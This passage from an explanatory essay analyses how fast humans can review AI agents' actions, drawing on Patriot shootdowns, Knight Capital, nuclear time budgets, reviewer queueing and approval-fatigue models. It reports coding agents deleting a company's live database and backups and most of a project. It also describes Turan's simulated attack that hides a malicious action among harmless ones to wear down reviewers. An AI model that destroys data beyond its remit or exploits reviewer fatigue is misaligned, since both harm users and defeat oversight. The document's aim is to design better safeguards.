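After this accident, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This improvised interlock was meant to give people a second look. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires. A launcher fired an interceptor at the false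 target, and it hit a US Navy F-18.

A single command both ended the hold and fired the missile, so nobody made a separate decision to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight. An agent's gateway should therefore keep "get ready" and "go ahead" as separate commands, so that a person who wants more time can't approve an action by accident.

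The two shootdowns killed three airmen. The Defense Science Board reported about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles, with eight confirmed successes, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Patriots were using a protocol suited to a heavy missile attack when there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

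The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. An Army briefing recommended running the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley is less hopeful, because people are very poor at staying alert for rare events. He recalls a general describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The time budget allows one minute for a crew that already understands the situation when that minute starts, but these crews had to use part of it to catch up.

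### What American weapons policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgment and doesn't require consent mode for every shot. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a military agent that disconnects servers.

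The word "appropriate" permits a fast automatic defence against a missile salvo, which a rule requiring approval for each shot would prevent. It also permits a crew whose only real contribution is to be present. Hawley makes this complaint about an earlier requirement for "positive human control". In his experience, nobody defined the term, and the requirement had little effect on how the Army built or ran its air defences. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders can't tell how much time it considers enough.

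The directive was last revised in January 2023, and that version may not last. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for human judgment into law. Under both the current wording and the Senate's, the department would decide how many seconds an operator needs.

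### Losses that grow by the minute

A missile does its damage at one moment, but the losses at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, built up over about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012 and came to about $460 million.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm. Knight had put new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. Old code on the eighth never registered that customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. The system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers.

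No single order was dangerous, so a reviewer looking at any one of them would have seen an ordinary trade. The harm came from the total, which depended on how long the system kept running:

exposure = loss rate × time to stop

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At a steady rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The real losses weren't steady, since they also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares, but the calculation shows what each minute of human diagnosis could cost.

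Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading had begun, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old code there too and made the problem worse. A stop button would not have been enough, because staff first had to work out what to stop.

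American rules already required a faster check that does not depend on a person noticing a problem. Under the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong.

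Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If these had grown evenly, they would have passed $2 million in under a second, and a working limit would have stopped the trading before anyone could have read an alert.

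AI agents can also do all their damage at once. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on an Anthropic model, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, said this took nine seconds and a single command to the company's hosting provider. The provider later recovered the data, but only because it still had a copy. A programmer watching the screen would have had almost no chance to interrupt. In consent mode, the speed of the deletion wouldn't have mattered, because the command would have run only after somebody approved it.

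### When engineers may count on an operator

Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they decide whether a person or an automatic system should respond to an accident. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 provides time criteria for this decision. The designer works out how long the plant has before it passes a safety limit, then subtracts the time operators need to notice and diagnose the fault, the time they need to work the controls, and the time the plant takes to respond. If there isn't enough time, the design can't rely on operators, and the protection has to start automatically.

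Nuclear regulators work with times that are long by software standards. Britain's regulator expects protection systems to work for about 30 minutes without human help. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks more closely at plans to use manual action as a backup for digital protection systems when the time available exceeds the time needed by less than 30 minutes. Reading a payment card is much easier than diagnosing a reactor, so the hospital doesn't need half an hour for each invoice. But it can borrow the nuclear industry's order of work, in which the designer has to show that a person has enough time to act before treating her as a safeguard.

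Chemical plants use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will happen. The method multiplies how often a dangerous fault occurs by the chance that each safeguard fails. If a fault occurs once in ten years, an operator responding to an alarm fails one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in 100, the accident should happen about once in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent of the fault and of each other.

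The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published a widely used handbook on the method in 2001. The handbook normally assigns a failure probability of 0.1 to a person taking a simple, well-documented action with a clear signal and at least 10 minutes to respond. A response slower than the hazard gets no credit, however skilled the person is.

Few approval prompts would meet this standard. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so an engineer who assumed a failure probability of 0.1 would underestimate accidents by a factor of nearly nine. The volunteers with the ledger screen failed 24% of the time with no time limit. On the assumptions in the table above, they would fail about 37% of the time with a 60-second window. A reviewer who sees only the agent's account of a request also fails the test of independence.

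These studies tested people under particular conditions, and a trained officer who reviews three requests a week might do far better. The hospital can use the 0.1 as a target in its own tests, where the officer would have to reject at least nine in ten bad requests before the deadline.

### How fast rules, classifiers and people respond

The table compares delays measured in different experiments. As an illustration, the last column shows how much Knight would have lost during each delay at its average rate.

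| Reviewer | Measured delay | Loss at Knight's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of the agent's internal state (Fayyazi and colleagues) | 9 to 19 microseconds | $2 to $3 |
| Gateway that intercepts and holds a request (Kodathala and colleagues) | 3.5 milliseconds | $600 |
| Small trained router (Chen and colleagues) | 1.57 seconds | $270,000 |
| Person with a plain prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 16.3 seconds | $2.8 million |
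| Language model that reads the agent's reasoning (Fayyazi and colleagues) | 33 seconds | $5.6 million |
| Person with the ledger (Hossain and colleagues) | 33.2 seconds | $5.7 million |

The gateway's 3.5 milliseconds is the closest available figure for how long a fixed-rule check takes, since checking a number against a limit adds very little time. But the language model that read the agent's reasoning took about as long as a person using the ledger, so a hospital that replaced its officer with that kind of model would have review available at all hours but wouldn't get faster decisions.

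The human times also leave out the wait for somebody to look, which is the largest part of many real delays. A reviewer who answers in 16 seconds but takes ten minutes to pick up her phone delays the decision by more than ten minutes. Monitoring after the fact can be slower still. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is adequate given how fast coding agents act. At Knight's average rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost about $307 million.

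Checks against a fixed limit are fast, but they can't show whether a trade is wise. It would be sensible to use them for harms that can be measured, such as excessive total spending, and to have the officer review requests that can wait for her.

### When waiting does the harm

After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation for each shot. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the decision in effect removed the Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, which he puts down to luck. Had the rule been in place earlier, it would have prevented both shootdowns, but it might also have prevented the nine engagements that protected coalition troops.

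The hospital can estimate when review is worth the wait. As before, q is the chance that a request is justified and D the harm from carrying out an unjustified one. Let r be the share of unjustified requests that the officer rejects. Let h be the harm from each second of delay to a justified request, and m her average time to answer. Waiting for her is better than acting at once when

(1 − q) × r × D > q × h × m

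The left side is the average harm her veto prevents, and the right side is the harm done during the wait for it. The formula leaves out the justified requests she rejects, and counting them would make review less attractive.

In the earlier example of the infected workstation, 90% of requests are justified, a wrong disconnection does 2 units of harm and a missed attack does 100. Suppose the 100 units build up evenly over an hour and the officer rejects 75.8% of unjustified requests. Waiting for her then reduces the expected harm only if she answers within about 6 seconds on average. No person can do that, so the agent should disconnect the workstation and tell her afterwards.

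For the medication server, suppose a wrong disconnection also does 100 units of harm. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as she answers within about five minutes. Her investigation takes 5 minutes 16 seconds, which seems slightly too slow, but if ringing the supplier raises her catch rate to 95%, the limit rises to about 6 minutes 20 seconds and the call is worth making. These figures are all invented, and the answer depends heavily on h, which a security team could estimate from how fast past intrusions spread.

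A long silence is a reason to stop waiting because it suggests that the reviewer isn't there. If her chance of answering in the next second stayed the same however long she had been silent, waiting would be as worthwhile after ten minutes as at the start. A deadline is therefore useful mainly for detecting an absent reviewer, and the gateway should set it by how quickly she usually answers as well as by how soon the harm occurs.

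According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memorandum from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026, tells commanders approving defences against drones to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum covers permission to field equipment, not individual shots. Weighing both risks is right, but if only a refusal needs a signed explanation, a busy official has an extra reason to approve. The hospital would do better to ask its officer for a reason for both approvals and refusals, or for neither.

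### Making more time

When the officer can't answer in time, the hospital can ask her to decide in advance. She might approve a rule, called a pre-authorised response, letting the agent isolate for up to an hour any salesperson's workstation that is sending malicious software to other machines, and requiring it to notify her at once. She can take as long as she likes to consider the rule and consult the people it affects, but she is approving actions she hasn't seen. The gateway should therefore check the rule's conditions against the network's own records instead of relying on the agent's statement that they hold.

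Hsu and colleagues describe this arrangement as the highest of their five tiers of autonomy for financial agents. At this tier, nobody approves individual actions, software blocks anything outside the agreed limits, and if the agent can't continue, the system moves as far as possible into a safe state that its owners have tested. Their example is card-fraud detection, where a bank has to accept or decline a payment within milliseconds. The F-16's ground-collision system is similar, since its designers decided in advance when it may take over from a pilot who can't respond.

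A smaller, reversible first step also gives the officer more time to answer. If the agent begins by blocking only the medication server's traffic to the unfamiliar address, the attacker may need ten more minutes to find another route. Under the earlier assumptions, about 84% of the officer's answers would arrive within a 60-second window, and almost all would arrive within ten minutes, when she could also ring the supplier. She gains no time if the attacker already has a second route.

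For harm that accumulates, a rate cap limits the loss during the time people need to notice and respond. The cap follows from the exposure formula:

highest safe rate = largest tolerable loss ÷ time to stop

Suppose the hospital can tolerate £30,000 of wrong payments and its finance office needs 15 minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent. The agent should then pay out no more than £2,000 a minute on average. Northfield's invoice for £18,400 would exceed this rate by itself, so the gateway should hold it for approval whatever the agent has spent that day. The cap will also slow the rush of legitimate payments at the end of the month. The office could raise it for those days, but should then have somebody watching who can stop the agent sooner.

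If the number of isolations is capped, an attack can spread faster than the agent is allowed to contain it. The hospital might therefore let the agent exceed the cap when an independent sensor confirms the spread, and call a second person as soon as the agent does so.

A safe holding state lets everyone wait without harm, as with a payment that hasn't left the bank. Many holding states are temporary. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, so the operator must decide before then. The Patriot launchers on standby were also in a holding state, but it failed because they could be ordered out of it without anyone deciding to fire.

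The medication server has no such state, but the hospital could create one by keeping a read-only copy of the current orders on a separate computer in each ward. The officer could then disconnect the server to cut off the attacker before ringing the supplier, and nurses could work from the copies in the meantime. The copies would be out of date as soon as a doctor changed an order, so the wards would also need a way to pass on changes by telephone, and the officer would need to know how often doctors change orders at night.

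## How much review work people can carry

In the time budget for the medication server, the officer needed 50 seconds to leave what she was doing. If she is already answering other requests, the wait depends on how many there are, and a small increase in their number can more than double the wait.

### One reviewer's queue

Suppose a company runs 50 agents. Each makes 20 consequential calls an hour, and the gateway holds 10% of them for a person, so requests reach the reviewer at an arrival rate of 100 an hour. The service time is how long she spends on a request once she starts it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, it was 33.2 seconds with the ledger screen. Her utilisation, ρ, is the share of her available time that the requests occupy:

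ρ = 100 × 33.2 ÷ 3,600 = 0.92

She has 8% of her time to spare, but requests still have to wait because they arrive unevenly. Four may come in while she is reading a fifth, and she couldn't have used the quiet minute beforehand to get ahead. For one reviewer, the average wait before she starts on a request is

wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average service time

which comes to about 6.6 minutes. Her spare time, 1 − ρ, is the divisor, so the wait grows very quickly as it runs out.

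| Share of calls held | Requests an hour | Utilisation of a single reviewer | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 46% | 28 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 8% | 80 | 74% | 1.6 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 10% | 100 | 92% | 6.6 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 10.5% | 105 | 97% | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 11% | 110 | 101% | Grows without limit | 12 seconds |

A second reviewer helps so much because a request then waits only when both reviewers are busy. These waiting times are long-run averages. If a reviewer starts the day with an empty queue, waits would take several hours to approach the longer averages.

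The company could instead keep one reviewer and have her work faster. If she took 16.3 seconds per request, the median for volunteers given a plain prompt, her utilisation would fall to 45% and the average wait to about 13 seconds. But those volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests, compared with 24% for those given the ledger.

Some of those mistakes may come back to her as extra work. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) count the time a team later spends correcting missed errors as part of the time each task takes. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe, and the reviewer has to clean up after each one she wrongly approves. Switching to the quick glance then saves her time only if a clean-up takes less than about an hour and a half.

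### Long reviews, bursts and deadlines

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently of one another and that review times follow an exponential distribution. The 33.2 seconds in the example was a median, and if review times are exponential, their average is about 48 seconds. That puts one reviewer's utilisation at 133%, so she never catches up. The company should therefore plan for two reviewers, which would keep the average wait to about 38 seconds.

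Review times may also vary more than an exponential distribution allows. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula, which multiplies the wait by (1 + c²) ÷ 2, where c² is the variance of the service times divided by the square of their average. For exponential times c² is 1, so the wait stays the same. Suppose that 19 requests in 20 take 20 seconds, and the twentieth takes 4 minutes 44 seconds because the reviewer has to phone someone. The average is still 33.2 seconds, but c² is 3, so the wait doubles to about 13 minutes. The calls may well be worth making, but they hold up the other requests in the queue.

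Requests from agents are also unlikely to arrive independently, because many agents can react to the same event. If a supplier's system comes back after an outage and all 50 agents ask to act at nine o'clock, the last request waits about 27 minutes with one reviewer and still about 13 with two, even if no other requests arrive. An attack on a hospital's network would probably produce such a burst, at a time when delay does the most harm.

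*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which describes an architecture for controlling agents in regulated industries, argues that human review has failed if the average wait exceeds the time in which someone could still undo the action. If nobody can answer in that time, the system should refuse the action. In Besanson's example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a decision.

This test is too lenient, because an average hides the long waits. With a single reviewer at 92% utilisation, the average wait is 6.6 minutes, well under ten, yet about a quarter of orders would still be unanswered after ten minutes. The true share would be somewhat lower, since expired orders leave the queue, but the system would still refuse many legitimate orders for lack of staff. A company should therefore set staffing by the share of requests that reviewers answer in time.

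### How a long queue weakens review

Reviewers may respond to a long queue by checking less. In a second part of their model, Bartolucci and Vivo imagine a reviewer who glances at each piece of AI output, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and studies it only if that chance is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of her time ÷ (effectiveness of checking × loss from a missed error)

When the queue is long, each minute a reviewer spends on one item delays more items behind it. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's worked examples, the work becomes riskier and the chance of error above which she studies an item rises from about 11% to 33%. She would then pass an item with a one-in-four chance of an error without studying it. The model assumes she is neither tired nor careless, so a rest would not make her check more, but a second reviewer would. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the parameters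 that produce these figures and did not take them from observing reviewers.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models approval fatigue instead. Each request that the guard (the software that decides what to hold) sends to the reviewer uses up some of her attention. The chance that she catches a dangerous request is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests she has reviewed and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything up to the 25th request. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

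Turan combined this simulated reviewer with real risk scores. The test set contained 125 actions by coding agents, and Turan had labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. The guard allowed actions that scored below a threshold and sent the others to the reviewer. A dangerous action got through if the guard allowed it or the reviewer missed it.

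| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Once the share of actions sent to the reviewer passes the safest level, sending more lets more dangerous actions through. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The levels also depend on one person's labels and on an unusually hard test set, in which two thirds of the actions were dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in three different roles, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. The simulated reviewer also starts out far better than real ones. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous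 commands even early in a session.

The order of the requests matters too. In this model, an extra request does harm only by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If she took the riskiest requests first, the extra ones would come later, and reviewing them could only help, since even a tired reviewer catches 20% of dangerous requests. But requests that need a quick answer can't wait to be sorted, so the problem remains for real-time review.

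Selective review also depends on how well the guard selects. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, and one of them, at a random position, is dangerous. By Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 100 catches the dangerous one about 56% of the time. If she sees only 25, she catches it whenever the guard includes it. Holding a quarter of the requests for review is therefore better than holding all of them only if the guard picks out more than about 56% of the dangerous ones.

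An attacker could exploit this fatigue by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. Turan simulated this with two guards and a reviewer with a capacity of 25. The first guard sent the reviewer 88% of the harmless actions, and after 50 of them the malicious action got through 40% of the time. The second guard sent 26%, and the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. By 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time. Holding fewer routine actions for review means the attacker needs more harmless actions, but a patient attacker can still succeed.

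### Supervising several drones

Researchers have studied a similar limit in people who supervise several drones at once. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people control one, two or four simulated drones. They compared manual control, consent mode and exception mode, and half the participants received automated advice that was sometimes wrong. Consent mode had some clear performance advantages over the other two. This suggests that requiring approval can help people who would otherwise do all the work by hand, and needn't be worse than letting the machine proceed. But the sample was small, and four drones generate far fewer decisions than 50 agents.

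The usual measure of how many vehicles one person can handle is called fan-out. If a drone can fly for nine minutes before it needs attention, and each intervention takes one minute, an operator can in principle look after ten drones:

fan-out = time without attention ÷ time per intervention + 1

The fan-out of ten assumes that the operator responds as soon as a drone needs her. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time the drone spends waiting to the time per intervention. If each drone in the example waits two minutes, the fan-out falls to four.

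Cummings and Mitchell used their four-drone simulator with the timed veto box to estimate how much waits reduce the number of drones an operator can handle. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them, not because they were busy with another. Capacity still fell by 36% in exception mode, where the automation should have relieved them of most of the work. An approval prompt reduces this problem only if the reviewer sees it.

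They also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If the same limit applied to approvals, a reviewer who averaged 33.2 seconds per request could answer about 76 requests an hour. At two held requests per agent per hour, she could serve about 38 agents, or 26 if she averaged 48 seconds. A limit from vehicle control may not apply to reading requests, but 70% is a better starting point for staffing than 100%.

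The queue formula probably underestimates waits at high utilisation, because it assumes that the reviewer always turns to the next request at once. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that busier operators left vehicles waiting longer because they used their attention inefficiently. The paper's simulation matched the experimental data better once it included this effect.

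### How people shed the load

Programmers who receive too many permission prompts can turn them off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts. Roughly 62% of users have used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

Users can also reduce approval requests with standing rules, which approve a type of action in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, warn that such rules reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. A programmer who wanted to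 stop approving one test script may have allowed any script the agent writes from then on.

These figures measure how often people avoid prompts, but not how much harm follows. Some of the bypassed sessions may have run on disposable machines, where a mistake does no harm.

Experienced users seem to replace approval with monitoring and a stop button. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which they turned on automatic approval more often than other users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Monitoring may suit a programmer who is watching the screen and can undo most changes, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

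*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of file problems and provides some evidence of the harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 31 of those, the prompts were uninformative, and in 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, with some reports in both groups. Review was the least common of the three causes, as failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and the model's own mistakes to 168. The reports can't show how risky it is to turn prompts off, because nobody knows how many people did so without incident.

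One of the reports shows how a legitimate task can lead someone to remove a safeguard. A user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its protection against deleting files so that it could clear out duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user only needed to allow one kind of deletion for a short time, but switching off the protection exposed every file.

### What review costs

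The opinion piece in The Business Times says human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of a banking agent's variable running costs, a figure it took from *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), an article by the consulting firm McKinsey. The figure excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance, and McKinsey says the model's processing costs more for tasks such as writing code. McKinsey describes no sample or method and names no bank. It also says it "would expect" experts to review 10 to 20% of cases when a bank takes on new customers, which sounds more like an assumption than a measurement.

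Other figures in the article allow a rough check. McKinsey estimates that taking on 2,500 customers with a conversational agent costs $10,000 to $15,000, and taking on 5,000 costs $15,000 to $20,000. Each additional customer therefore costs about $2. If oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of that, and experts review 10 to 20% of cases, each review costs about $7 to $15. That would pay for several minutes of an expert's time, so the claim is at least plausible. However, the figures come from different examples, so combining them may not be valid.

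Human oversight can make up a large share of the running cost without being expensive. McKinsey estimates that the total cost of opening an account can fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30, including human oversight.

A company that wants quick answers also has to pay reviewers for idle time. If each reviewer costs $60 an hour and a request takes 33.2 seconds, the work itself costs about 55 cents per request. But with two reviewers and 100 requests an hour, the company pays $1.20 per request, because each reviewer is idle more than half the time. That idle time keeps the average wait to 9 seconds. Keeping two people on duty day and night takes 336 hours a week, or about ten full-time staff at 35 hours each.

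### Batches, shifts and quotas

The reviewer would have fewer interruptions if she answered requests in hourly batches. She might also notice that six payments to one supplier add up to more than the contract allows. But each request would wait half an hour on average before she began, which is acceptable for an invoice but too slow to help during an attack.

Batching works best when the agent can keep working in the meantime without affecting anything real. The researchers who collected the 290 reports built a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts or discards them at the end of the session. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. The system still asks before the agent reads a sensitive file, because a leaked password can't be made secret again.

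The risk is that the user accepts the whole batch without reading it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agents like part of the job, so only the user could catch them.

Rotating reviewers looks very effective in Turan's model because the model assumes that each reviewer starts out perfect. Four people who each took 25 of 100 requests would catch every dangerous one. Real reviewers, even fresh ones, also miss dangerous requests because those requests are rare. A change of shift also loses information. If the first reviewer refuses a payment at 4:55, the agent can ask again at 5:05 and reach somebody who doesn't know about the refusal. The gateway should therefore show earlier refusals of similar requests on the card.

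A quota limits how many requests one person has to review in a given period. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a separate quota for each level of risk and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers look at them and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the quota, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

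If the gateway allows requests above the quota, an attacker can use up the quota with harmless requests and then send the malicious one. If it refuses them, the attacker can use up the quota to block a disconnection that the hospital urgently needs. Reserving some of the reviewer's capacity for protective actions would help with the second problem.

Moving urgent requests to the front of the queue takes even fewer resources. Suppose five of the 100 requests an hour are urgent, and the single reviewer takes them as soon as she finishes the request she is reading. The average wait for urgent requests falls from 6.6 minutes to about 32 seconds, while the wait for the rest rises only to 6.9 minutes. The gateway has to assign the urgent label, because an agent that could label its own requests would have a reason to mark them all urgent.

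A company can also limit how many agents it runs, for example to the 38 that one reviewer could serve at 70% utilisation. This keeps review from becoming a formality, but the company loses the work the other 12 agents would have done. The limit is also imprecise, because one agent that works twice as fast creates as many requests as two. A limit on held requests per hour would be more accurate, provided that agents slow down when they reach it and the gateway doesn't hold fewer of their actions to stay under it.

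Any of these limits can be too strict. Employees who can't get an agent approved may run one from a personal account, which the gateway can't monitor. Too little work can also make a reviewer less attentive. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce an operator's awareness of what is happening. A reviewer with three requests a day probably needs other work, ideally work that keeps her familiar with the systems the agents are changing.
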